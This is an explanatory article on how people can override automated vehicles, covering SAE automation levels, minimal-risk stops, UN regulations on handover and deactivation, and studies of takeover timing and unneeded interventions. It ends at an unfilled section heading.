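# Human override of automated vehicles: refusing a pull-over, forcing a stop, and telling real instructions from fake ones

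## What does it mean to override an automated vehicle?

An automated vehicle can do all the driving itself for at least part of a trip. A person overrides it by cancelling, changing or delaying what it would otherwise do. Suppose a driverless taxi is taking a passenger home late at night when lights start flashing behind it, and it begins to pull over. The passenger sees an unmarked car and doubts that the people in it are police. She wants the taxi to keep going, at least until it reaches a busier street, but she has no controls within reach.

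Philip Koopman (2022), in *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle*, raised the hypothetical case of a passenger who overrides a police stop until an emergency dispatcher confirms it. He pointed to a report of an alleged impostor who had pulled over a van full of real detectives. The driver of an ordinary car decides for herself whether to stop and is responsible for that decision, but in an automated taxi it is unclear whose decision it is. The answer depends partly on what the software is doing when it pulls over and partly on what the passenger wants it to do instead.

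### Driver, fallback user, passenger

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, a body that writes engineering standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the dynamic driving task as steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task does not include deciding where to go and when. So a passenger who types in a new destination has not interfered with the driving, whereas one who pulls an emergency lever has. Some requests are hard to classify. A passenger who wants to get out at a red light halfway home is asking to end the trip immediately, but, as Koopman notes, a change of destination might have the same result.

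SAE's six levels of driving automation are defined by who does which part of the driving task. At level 0 the driver does all of it. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system controls either steering or speed (level 1) or both (level 2) while the driver watches the road and steps in whenever necessary. At level 3 an automated driving system (ADS) does the whole task, but a fallback user, normally the person in the driving seat, is expected to take over when the system issues a request to intervene or when something obviously breaks. At level 4 the ADS also handles its own failures and can stop the vehicle without help. Level 5 is the same, without level 4's restrictions on place and conditions. While a level 4 or 5 system is on, everybody in the vehicle is a passenger, including anyone sitting behind a steering wheel.

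The levels describe features, and one car can have several features. Someone with a level 4 motorway feature is a driver on the way to the motorway, a passenger once the feature is on, and a driver again after switching it off to leave. The feature's design determines these roles, not how people behave. A fallback user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback user, and the system still depends on her.

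The most important distinction for overriding is between level 3 and level 4. SAE expects a level 3 system to give up control as soon as the fallback user asks for it, because she may have noticed a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A level 4 or 5 system may delay handing over control, and its designers may leave out any way of taking over. These are definitions, and the binding rules on when a car must yield to the person in the driving seat are separate. *Driving Automation Definitions*, from the plain-language website Newly Possible, makes the same distinction from the user's side. It divides trips into five types, including two in which nobody needs to drive for any reason, and only one of those two allows the user to drive if she wants to. A private car with a steering wheel and a taxi without one can both be at level 4, but the passenger in the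 opening case would have very different options in each.

### How an automated vehicle comes to a stop

Engineers design an ADS for particular conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). One system might work only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, and another only inside a mapped city centre. It can be unclear when a vehicle has left its domain. SAE gives the example of a level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. Where the paint is faded for a short stretch, the feature can keep driving by following the map and the car in front. When the lines disappear for longer, it issues a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene").

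A takeover request is an alert that the fallback user must promptly resume driving. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready. The user then either drives on or, if the vehicle is not fit to continue, stops it. Level 4 vehicles with a driving seat may show a similar alert near the edge of their operating domain. SAE does not call this a request to intervene, because the passenger can ignore it and the vehicle will still stop by itself.

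That stop is the minimal risk manoeuvre, and the resulting state is the minimal risk condition. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the manoeuvre aims at "minimising risks in traffic" by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition, and the condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Neither definition specifies where the vehicle should stop. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, describes a motorway car with a minor sensor fault moving to the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, and a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) stopping where it is. According to SAE, a vehicle might even drive itself back to the depot. These differences support the complaint in a post published by the Stanford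 Center for Internet and Society (2022) that the term is ambiguous.

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted its first regulation on fully driverless systems, numbered 185 in the papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online archive of regulatory documents. Drafts in the archive use a new name, "mitigated risk condition". Draft guidance there describes one as a full stop with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights, in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulation was about a month from entering into force. However, a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still described the text as a draft and set out how countries could object to it or decline to apply it.

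"Mitigated" is arguably the more accurate word. Wolfgang Kröger and Leon Brettin, two engineers working on private cars at level 4, point out in their preprint *Automated vehicles* (2026) that the stopped state is only the least risky one available at that moment. A car that halts in a live motorway lane may have taken the best option available and still be in serious danger. They collected nearly 30 reasons why a system might start the manoeuvre, including faults (a failed power supply), sudden changes in conditions (flash ice), limits of the ODD, and things that the designers never considered. The list also includes violent interventions by the occupants, so an attempted override can itself trigger a stop. Their ranking of stopped positions rests on judgement and two brainstorming sessions, not crash data, though the danger of stopping in a live motorway lane is clear without it.

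Kröger and Brettin also found that regulators have written far more about how a vehicle enters the stopped state than about how it leaves it. Under EU rules, the vehicle may leave that state only after its own checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The rules they examined include no procedure for removing a defective car from the road while the cause remains.

By SAE's definitions, the taxi in the opening case is responding to an ordinary event on the road when it pulls over for a police car, as it would be if it braked for a pedestrian. It is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, because nothing has failed and, unless its designers excluded police stops from its domain, it is still within that domain. The two kinds of stop look alike to a passenger, but a rule about leaving the minimal risk condition would not obviously apply to this one.

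### Who can give the vehicle an instruction

Six kinds of people can instruct an automated vehicle, but they can give it very different instructions. The table follows SAE and EU definitions, except for "road safety agent", the UN term for police officers and others with authority to direct traffic.

| Who | Position | What they can instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | In the driving seat, with assistance on or off | Anything; an assistance system gives way at once |
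| Fallback user | Normally in the driving seat, with the ADS on | Hand over control; she then drives or stops |
| Passenger | Anywhere in the vehicle | A destination; in some designs a stop, or a request to drive |
| Remote staff | Outside the vehicle | Advice, a new path, approval of a manoeuvre; in some systems, direct control |
| Fleet operator | Outside the vehicle | Start of service, trips, withdrawal from service |
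| Road safety agent | On or near the road | Signals and orders that the ADS has to detect and follow |

The row for remote staff covers two different jobs. A remote assistant gives information while the ADS keeps driving. In one of SAE's examples, the vehicle has stopped for an object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. A remote driver steers and brakes from a distance and has authority to overrule the ADS. The European Commission's "remote intervention operator" is closer to the assistant and may not drive. This operator can request a minimal risk manoeuvre, confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary, change the stopping points, and, after a minimal risk manoeuvre, ask the ADS to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

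Legal titles do not correspond exactly to these jobs. Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* compares jurisdictions and does not settle on a single definition of the operator that covers them all. Florida and Texas treat the engaged ADS itself as the operator for traffic law, while France splits the work between a system operator, a transport organiser and remote personnel.

SAE concludes that a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a certain stop sign is not a remote driver. She has created a condition that the automated driving system (ADS) senses and must respond to, and in this respect SAE treats her like a motorist who flashes his headlamps to invite someone to overtake. Although she has real authority, the vehicle detects her instruction through the same cameras and microphones it uses for everything else on the street. Draft UN guidance held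 by GlobalAutoRegs would require an ADS to have strategies for detecting and responding to such instructions. A manufacturer could meet the requirement by having the vehicle hand control to a fallback user, if there is one, call on remote staff, or let the officer drive.

### Four kinds of override

The simplest demand is that the vehicle stop. A passenger may feel ill or claustrophobic, want to get away from another passenger, or smell smoke. For vehicles without driving controls, SAE envisages something like an emergency lever. When a passenger uses it, the ADS pulls onto a shoulder if there is one and otherwise stops in its path. The risk is that the passenger then steps out into fast traffic or onto a bridge with no footway.

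A passenger who refuses a stop or a pull-over, like the taxi passenger, wants the vehicle to keep moving. If it does, the reason for stopping, whether a failing brake or a genuine officer, is still there.

Making a stopped vehicle move is a further step. Koopman's examples are a passenger under threat at a traffic light and a family trying to leave a burning town in a car whose software will not let it drive into heavy smoke. People may be standing close to the stopped vehicle, and other drivers may have adjusted to it. Kröger and Brettin warn that a car that sets off after standing for a while can confuse the traffic around it. The opening case can turn into this one within seconds. If the taxi has already stopped, the passenger who wants it to keep going is now asking it to drive off, and a man walking up to the door could be in the way.

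Taking the controls differs from all of these because it replaces the driver. The ADS may be performing well at that moment, and the person who takes over may have been reading. SAE gives the example of a fast convoy with small gaps between vehicles, where a system might leave the convoy before handing control to a human. EU rules are stricter for vehicles that can run with or without a driver, which may switch between the two modes only at a standstill. For automated valet parking at 30 km/h or less, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires tests showing that people can override or deactivate the system from outside and inside the vehicle. In the inside test, driving then continues according to the manufacturer's declared strategy, so the manufacturer has considerable influence over what an intervention achieves.

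None of this settles who should have which powers, since the passenger may be a licensed adult, someone who is drunk, or an eight-year-old.

### Instructions to the user and instructions to the vehicle

A takeover request goes from the vehicle to the fallback user, and it works only if that person notices it, understands it and is fit to act. When police signal a vehicle from outside, the automated driving system (ADS) has to detect the signal, work out that it is meant for this vehicle, and have some basis for treating the sender as entitled to give it. How to establish that entitlement is a separate problem.

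In the taxi, both happen at once. The flashing lights are directed at the vehicle, while a message on the cabin screen saying that the taxi is pulling over for the police and asking the passenger to stay seated would be directed at her. That message could come from the real system, working as designed, and still be wrong, because the system is relying only on the lights.

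## When must the car yield to the person in the driving seat?

A car with driver assistance must yield to its driver at any moment. A car that is driving itself with a fallback user at the wheel must normally yield too, but it may first check that she meant to intervene, and in a few situations it may reduce the effect of her input. If the automated driving system (ADS) needs no fallback user, it may keep control for a while, or its designers may give the person in the driving seat no way to take over. These rules come from a road traffic treaty and four UN technical regulations, the newest of which is not yet in force.

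### The treaty behind the rules

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common traffic rules for its member countries, which do not include the United States. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times, and Article 13 requires the driver to have it under control in all circumstances. Read strictly, these articles made it doubtful whether a car could lawfully steer or brake by itself, even to keep its driver from drifting out of a lane.

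Article 8(5bis), in force since 2016, removed most of that doubt. A system that influences driving is compatible with the convention if it meets the international technical rules for vehicles, which in practice means the UN regulations. A system that does not meet them is still compatible if the driver can override it or switch it off. People often summarise the article as requiring this of every such system, but the condition is only a fallback for systems that no UN regulation covers. For all other systems, the technical regulations now determine when the car must yield. Even where the condition applies, an off switch would satisfy it, whether or not the driver could also override the system by pulling on the steering wheel.

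The United Nations treaty record dates the proposal of Article 34bis, on automated driving, to January 2021 and the notice of its acceptance to January 2022. The article took effect that July. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle is using an ADS that complies with the applicable technical rules and with the country's own law on operating it. This applies only in the territory where those national rules apply. The article does not mention override, so a country can comply with the convention whether it permits cars that never yield to anyone inside them or requires a wheel and pedals.

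### Overriding is different from switching off

Most new cars that steer and control their speed at the same time are at level 2, and the person in the driving seat is still the driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers these systems, defines driver override as any temporary intervention by the driver through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering. Deactivation, by contrast, ends the assistance. If a driver presses the accelerator to pass a lorry and then lifts her foot, she has overridden the system, and it may continue assisting her afterwards.

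At level 2, the difference between overriding part of the system and switching it off matters little, because the driver is responsible for the driving throughout. With an ADS, a person who has overridden only the speed control may believe that she has switched the whole system off. She may also make the opposite mistake, switching the whole system off when she believes she has overridden only the speed control, and then nobody is steering. To guard against a related mistake, Regulation 171 prohibits any other system that keeps the car moving from starting automatically when a driver switches the assistance off.

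The regulation lets the driver safely override or deactivate the system "at any time". Much of the rest of the text is meant to make that right usable. The driver must have enough time to react to and correct anything the system does, even when it fails, reaches its limits or is halfway through a lane change. UNECE lists ways to do this, such as limiting how strongly the system can steer, adjusting the car's position in the lane and monitoring the driver. After a fault, the assistance must fade out gradually if that is safe. If the system reaches its limits in a bend and a front tyre starts to cross the line while the driver is not steering, the system must warn her and must not suddenly stop supporting the steering.

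If the driver does not respond to a series of warnings, a level 2 car brings itself to a stop. If the car can propose or start lane changes itself, it must also be able to move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane while stopping, where that is safe. It must still yield if the driver then takes the wheel.

### What counts as an override

Even if drivers have a general right to override the car, someone must decide which actions count as an override. Under UN Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, the driver must be able to interrupt both the collision warning and the braking by any positive action that indicates she is aware of the emergency. The regulation's examples are pressing the accelerator all the way down and operating the direction indicator. Resting a foot lightly on the accelerator would not count, because it doesn't indicate that the driver has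 noticed the emergency. The manufacturer gives the testing body a list of the actions that its cars accept.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, applies the same idea to a level 3 system. It was the first UN regulation under which a car could do the whole driving task, and it covers roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. According to the United Nations (2020) treaty page, it entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version limited the system to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. Its introduction, in a copy hosted by the legal research site Lexploria, states that the driver can override the system at any time. The detailed provisions are more qualified and differ for each control.

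Steering overrides the system when the input passes a "reasonable threshold" meant to rule out accidental steering. A knee that knocks the wheel should not disconnect the system, nor should the arm of someone who has dozed off. The threshold must include both a force and a duration, and it must vary with how attentive the user is. The user counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, or if her head movements are mainly directed towards the driving task. The regulation sets no figure in newtons, so the manufacturer chooses one and defends it to the approval authority.

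If the user brakes harder than the system, or holds the car at a standstill, her input overrides the system. Pressing the accelerator may override the system's speed control, but the regulation does not require this, and pressing it must not make the car break the regulation's other requirements, such as those on following distance. The rules presumably differ because unneeded braking usually causes less damage than unneeded acceleration. Pressing either pedal beyond a threshold also immediately triggers a takeover request.

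Braking switches off the ADS if the user is also holding the wheel. If she isn't, the car still slows down as she wishes, but the ADS keeps steering until she responds to the takeover request. That seems sensible, because otherwise a person who braked in alarm without holding the wheel would leave the car with no one steering it.

### When the car may weaken or delay the input

Regulation 157 allows the system to reduce or suppress an input on any control if it has detected that the input would cause an imminent collision. For example, if a fallback user looks up from her phone, sees brake lights ahead and steers left towards a passing motorcycle, the system may resist her steering. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the danger of collision has passed. The manufacturer may handle override differently after a severe fault in the car or the system.

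These exceptions depend on the sensors being right. A system that correctly detects the motorcycle prevents a crash, but if it detects a vehicle that isn't there, it could hold the user in her lane while she tries to avoid a real hazard. The regulation allows this risk only when a collision is imminent. Manufacturers may not use the exceptions just because the ADS has a better plan or passengers would find the user's steering uncomfortable.

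In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, presented in 2018, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues at the supplier Bosch and several German universities tested a car with much wider powers. In a simulator, 24 people drove manually and the car overrode them on two routes. On one, a police car shot across a junction as they pulled away, and their car braked and steered to avoid it. On the other, they missed a sign while taking a photograph and writing a message as instructed, and the car braked hard and turned left to spare them a detour. Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 38 to 39 after the emergency and 52 to 58 after the saved detour.

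The phone task probably explains much of that gap, as Maurer and colleagues suggest. Workload did not differ significantly whether the car announced its intervention with beeps or a spoken explanation. The participants came from Bosch and a nearby university, and all but one described themselves as keen on technology. An experiment of this size cannot establish when drivers in general would accept being overruled, but it illustrates how far an intervening car could go beyond Regulation 157, which lets the system block an input only if it would cause a crash.

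Under SAE's definitions, a level 4 or 5 system may delay disengaging even when no collision is expected, because it does not need the user and may determine that it is a bad time to disengage. Vehicle approval rules determine whether a manufacturer may build a car that does this.

### Regulation 185 and its two kinds of feature

Those rules are now changing. UN Regulation 185, which the vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, covers automated driving in general, from cars and vans to buses and lorries. It is not yet in force. Under the procedure set out by the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A parallel global technical regulation, number 26, covers countries such as the United States that do not use UN type approvals.

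The new regulation takes a different approach from Regulation 157. It requires a manufacturer to show that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, without prescribing fixed test procedures, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, for the authority to review. Japan's representative made the same point to the forum, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A rule about handing over control is therefore more likely to specify an outcome than a force or a number of seconds, and two manufacturers could meet it with cars that feel quite different to the person at the wheel.

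Regulation 185 sorts automated features into two types, which correspond roughly to SAE's levels 3 and 4. Type 1 features rely on a fallback user, while type 2 features don't need one for any response. A type 2 feature may still be fitted to a car with people in it, according to an SAE clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). When the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, both types must aim to stop in a safe place while obeying the traffic rules.

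Under this regulation, either the system or the user can start the deactivation procedure, during which the car must establish whether the user is "suitably engaged". As adopted, the test includes contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at the "driving task relevant area". The drafters changed "a" relevant area to "the" relevant area in spring 2026 and explained the phrase in draft guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the area consists of the windscreen, the left and right windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, the user may need to have looked at only one of these zones or at several.

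Someone who glances at the windscreen while thinking about an email could pass that check. The introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges that driver monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver is cognitively disengaged, facing forward with her mind elsewhere. A camera can detect that a user is not ready far more reliably than it can confirm that she is ready.

### The dispute over deactivation

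In May 2026, a month before the vote, the working group had already listed deactivation among the provisions needing amendment or improvement. In late September, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, submitted a set of changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. These changes give a good idea of what the adopted text leaves open.

One gap concerns how the ADS should respond when the user asks for control. The sponsors think the present wording could be misread as requiring it to begin deactivation at every request. Under their amendment, a type 2 feature would begin deactivation only if it can assess the user as available to drive. They also want the regulation to state clearly that the ADS must respond to a request. These demands are compatible if a response can be a refusal. Someone who has been drinking on the back seat of her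 own car, climbs forward and presses the button would then receive a refusal.

Another proposed change concerns when the procedure starts, which the text does not clearly define for deactivations started by the system. The sponsors would specify that a message telling the user to get ready because the motorway feature will end soon does not count as the start. Without that rule, the time allowed for taking over might begin to run while the user still has several kilometres to go.

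They propose a gradual handover. The ADS would keep the vehicle safe until the procedure is complete, reducing its own steering and braking as the user takes over. It could increase them again if reducing them made the car unstable. If the user were not suitably engaged when the available time ran out, the ADS would end the handover and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had asked for control, it could instead resume driving. Either way, it would have to tell the user promptly that the handover had ended and why.

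The sponsors would also stop treating contact with the steering wheel as evidence that the driver is ready. Instead, she would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transfer. The change makes sense because a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while leaning far back in the seat. Finally, as soon as deactivation starts, the car would suspend videos and other activities that it allows only during automated driving. Music and navigation, which a driver may also use during manual driving, would continue. Regulation 157 already requires the car to suspend such activities on its own displays when it issues a takeover request.

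None of this is law, and it may take years to settle. The working group's plan for the next phase runs to 2028. The guidance document that interprets the regulation is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A British paper submitted in September found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

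The proposal to let the ADS carry on after a failed request is the hardest to judge. SAE expects a level 3 system to release control at once, because the user may have noticed a problem the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A system that resumed driving because the camera could not find the user's eyes would then be driving a defective car against the wishes of the only person who knows about the defect. But a system that releases control whenever somebody pulls at the wheel will sometimes hand it to a person who is barely awake. One way to reduce this conflict would be to treat stopping separately from driving, so that a user who is not ready to drive could still be entitled to make the car stop. The proposal does not rule this out, because it permits the ADS to resume driving but does not require it.

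### From takeover request to late grab

The timing is clearest under Regulation 157, which gives numbers. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway while its fallback user watches a film on the built-in screen. The ADS detects roadworks it cannot handle and prompts her to take over, but she does nothing. The table assumes that the car keeps its speed until the minimal risk manoeuvre begins and then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. The regulation's target is 4 or less.

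| Time | What happens | Speed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Takeover request; the film disappears; the ADS keeps driving | 100 km/h | 0 m |
| 4 s | Latest moment for the warning to escalate and to include something she can feel, such as a vibrating seat | 100 km/h | 111 m |
| 10 s | Earliest normal start of the minimal risk manoeuvre; hazard lights come on | 100 km/h | 278 m |
| 13 s | She grabs the wheel | 78 km/h | 352 m |
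| 24 s | Standstill, if she had not intervened | 0 km/h | 471 m |

The ten seconds are a minimum, so the system may wait longer if it has room. A severe fault removes the minimum, and the manoeuvre can begin at once. A user who is used to ordinary takeover requests might therefore expect time she does not have.

The effect of her grab at 13 seconds depends on how she does it. If she looks at the road and steers firmly enough to pass the threshold, the ADS switches off, the manoeuvre ends, and she is driving at 78 km/h among vehicles that may be going much faster. If she takes hold of the wheel but barely turns it, the ADS may switch off only after confirming that she is attentive. If she is still looking at the dark screen, the car keeps braking. A hard pull could still override it, although the threshold may be higher for someone who is not looking at the road. If she steers towards a lane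 with another car in it, the system may suppress her steering.

She could also use only the brake. If she brakes harder than the system is braking, the car slows faster, while the ADS keeps steering until her hands are on the wheel. For someone who has just looked up from a film, this may well be the safest option on an empty road, but a poor one with a lorry close behind. How well people do this has to be measured in experiments, and the regulation's timings do not depend on her skill.

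Under the amendments proposed for Regulation 185, the same grab would start a gradual handover. The car would check her position, gaze and response, and would reduce its own steering as she took over. If the car began to weave, it would take some of the steering back. For a second or two she and the ADS would both be steering, and she might feel resistance without knowing whether the car was helping her, refusing her or failing. The amendments would require warning signals to continue until the handover is complete or has ended. If the car then refused her, it would also have to tell her why, but she would be travelling at more than 20 metres a second when it did.

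## Do people make the situation safer when they take over?

People who take over from an automated driving system (ADS) sometimes prevent a crash and sometimes cause one. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has evidence of both from its test drivers. In simulators, many people interrupt manoeuvres that the car would have completed without trouble, and a few of them crash. Nobody knows whether takeovers prevent more harm than they cause in everyday traffic, mainly because we can't observe what would have happened if the person had done nothing.

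### How long it takes to regain control

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the takeover request to the first deliberate steering or braking. A 2019 analysis of 129 studies found an average of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to Karakaya's doctoral thesis, *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Technical University of Munich, 2024). In the experiments the thesis reviews, people looked up at the road after 0.6 to 0.9 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.3 to 1.8 seconds. People can do both before they understand what is going on.

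People took longer to take control if they were holding a device, had never practised a takeover, or had more time available. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that drivers in a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. UN Regulation 157 normally allows ten seconds, which is plenty for the average person, but the slowest people in these studies would still have been getting ready when the car began to stop.

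Drivers who take over quickly can still steer clumsily. *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, by Louw, Merat and Jamson, describes an early simulator experiment in which 16 drivers aged 19 to 26 followed another car at 108 km/h. They either drove themselves or let the automation drive for a minute while they watched the road or read aloud from a tablet. Then the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds ahead, and the automation switched off with a beep. Nobody hit the vehicle, but after automated driving people started steering later and swerved harder than when they had been driving all along, even if they had been watching the road. Each driver went through 13 trials, so they probably learned to expect the obstacle, and a surprised driver might do worse.

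Later experiments also measure how much time drivers want. For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology issued takeover requests at 100 km/h, seven seconds before a crash site, while drivers were doing a memory task. They asked the drivers how many more or fewer seconds they would have liked in order to pass the site safely and comfortably. This preferred time may well be longer than the minimum needed to avoid a crash.

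Wang and Zhou studied takeovers on real roads in cars with level 2 assistance, which the driver is supposed to supervise. They reviewed 6,206 takeovers by hand, leaving out those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before.

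The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because a car closing on another keeps losing margin until somebody brakes hard enough, and people need a moment to build up pressure on the pedal. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. This is a good reason to keep a car's collision protection active just after a handover. The drivers may not be typical, because the recordings come from the researchers' own cars and volunteers using openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system.

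### Interventions the car did not ask for

*What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) tested what makes people take over without a request. The study was run at the Japan Automobile Research Institute, and all 23 participants were researchers there. They sat in a simulated level 3 car on a two-lane street with a speed limit of 40 km/h. A parked vehicle blocked the lane, so the car had to use the oncoming lane to get past. Each person went through 12 versions of this scenario. Participants knew that the ADS would never ask them to take over, but not that it could handle every version.

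People intervened in 57 of the 276 overtakes, about one in five, and after another 108 they said they had wanted to. How often they intervened depended heavily on the gap in oncoming traffic.

| Gap in oncoming traffic | What the ADS did | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 m ("no oncoming vehicle") | Overtook without stopping | 8 of 92 |
| About 266 m | Stopped, waited, then overtook | 34 of 92 |
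| About 33 m | Stopped, waited, then overtook | 15 of 92 |

The study's abstract says all the interventions happened close to oncoming traffic, but the eight in the first row did not. In the middle row, the oncoming car was distant, which left room for disagreement about whether to go or wait, and participants doubted that the ADS had detected it. Some also found the system too slow or too cautious. Slightly more than half of the interventions came as the automated car approached the parked vehicle, and about a third as it moved into the oncoming lane.

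Muslim and colleagues conclude that people took over because the automated overtaking seemed unsafe, although the ADS had classified it as safe. Drivers generally moved sideways faster than the system did, but stayed within the normal range for overtaking. Nothing in the results suggests that they reduced the risk, but they had little opportunity to, since the researchers had built a system that made no mistakes. Real users cannot count on having such a system, and those who take over whenever they are in doubt will interrupt some safe manoeuvres.

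Interventions were even more common when the car was stopping itself. Karakaya put 56 people in a simulated car that met an obstacle on a motorway and announced a minimal risk manoeuvre. Each person experienced one stop in the lane and one on the hard shoulder, and the car would have stopped safely without intervention. About 64% intervened at least once, on average six seconds after the announcement. Most of them tried to overtake the obstacle on the left. They did not reliably notice traffic coming from behind, and there were four crashes.

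For one group, Karakaya disconnected the pedals and made the steering wheel very hard to turn against the car's planned path. As many people intervened in this group as in the group with working controls, but this group had more crashes and other dangerous events. Some people forced the car into the next lane and then could not brake or accelerate. He concludes that if a manufacturer wants to block input during a stop, it has to block all of it, including the steering.

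Advice worked better. In a second experiment, with 36 people, a display projected onto the windscreen showed the car's planned path and marked the obstacle. Another version also recommended what to do. About 73% of participants intervened at least once. The recommendations did not change how many people intervened, but when there was traffic in the next lane, they cut the share who moved into it anyway from 70% to 21%. Collisions still happened with both versions.

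Karakaya also tested how well 35 people driving nearby coped with these manoeuvres. They coped best when the automated car stopped on the shoulder and worst when it stopped in its lane. A swerve to the left, imitating a driver's intervention, came in between. So a driver has reason not to sit still while the car stops in a live motorway lane, even if her way of avoiding it is dangerous.

### How people decide whether to trust the car's advice

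Sometimes the car only makes a suggestion, and the person decides whether to follow it. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, built a model of this choice. They first asked 315 people in China to rate the outcomes of following or ignoring suggestions about routes, overtaking and avoiding a collision, on a scale from −10 to 10. Respondents had to assume that the suggestions were correct. The model then allows for a system that is sometimes wrong:

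value of a choice = *p* × (its rating if the suggestion is right) + (1 − *p*) × (its rating if the suggestion is wrong)

Suppose the car suggests that the driver need not avoid another vehicle at a junction. In the survey, carrying on had an average rating of 2.77 if the suggestion was right and −3.96 if it was wrong. Avoiding the vehicle averaged 0.25 if the suggestion was right and 5.57 if it was wrong. When the system's accuracy, *p*, is 90%, carrying on has an expected rating of about 2.10 and avoiding has 0.78, so the driver should accept the suggestion. When *p* is 60%, the expected ratings are 0.08 and 2.38, so the driver should overrule it. The two choices have equal expected ratings when *p* is about 79%.

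Zhang and colleagues then ran two simulator experiments with 54 participants each, who watched an automated drive and answered suggestions by pressing a key. Without a time limit, participants took about 3.5 seconds and scored 15% below the best possible value. The shortfall grew to 24% with a limit of 2.5 seconds, 38% with 1.5 seconds, and 49% with half a second. Under time pressure, they relied on simple rules, following the system more often when a collision was at stake and choosing the cautious option more often for overtaking and routes.

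These shortfalls are easy to over-interpret. The best possible value comes from average survey ratings of safety and time saved, so a driver who cautiously stays behind a slow lorry can score poorly without being in any danger. Participants also never saw the consequences of their choices or touched a steering wheel. But the basic finding is plausible, and it is an argument against late suggestions, because someone with half a second to decide is unlikely to weigh up the car's accuracy.

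The researchers also tested warning beeps with eight participants. Participants achieved 79% of the best value when the car beeped only in situations where people tended to choose badly, compared with 41% when it always beeped and 29% when it never did. Eight people are far too few to establish how large the benefit is, although it makes sense that a constant beep soon loses its effect.

### Why remote staff step in too early

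Remote staff intervene when they don't need to, even though they have more time than a driver and stepping in may only mean asking a colleague to look at a vehicle. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to monitor recorded video of between three and nine automated vehicles and pass any stuck vehicle to a remote driver. A timer showed how long each vehicle had been stopped, and a short message gave the reason. After ten seconds, the border around the video normally turned amber, meaning the vehicle had stopped but would probably move again soon.

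For one long stop in each session, the researchers left out the amber border. Participants then called for help more often, both when the vehicle needed it and when it did not. The researchers had expected them to overlook vehicles that needed help. Without a sign that waiting was fine, participants seem to have assumed that something was wrong. Bogg and Birrell attribute the extra calls to an urge to act and to resolve unfinished business. Participants had also learned to expect the amber border and could have taken its absence for a fault, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the calls.

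The reassuring border prevented needless calls but also discouraged some useful ones. Participants were more likely to step in the longer a stop lasted, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the unnecessary calls came while passengers were getting in or out, which participants could not follow without a view of the cabin. A camera or a message that a passenger was still unloading her bags might have prevented many of these calls. Whether the vehicle's message asked for help mattered most. Participants stepped in 92% of the time when it did and 6% of the time when it did not.

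### The motorcycle crash of 2018

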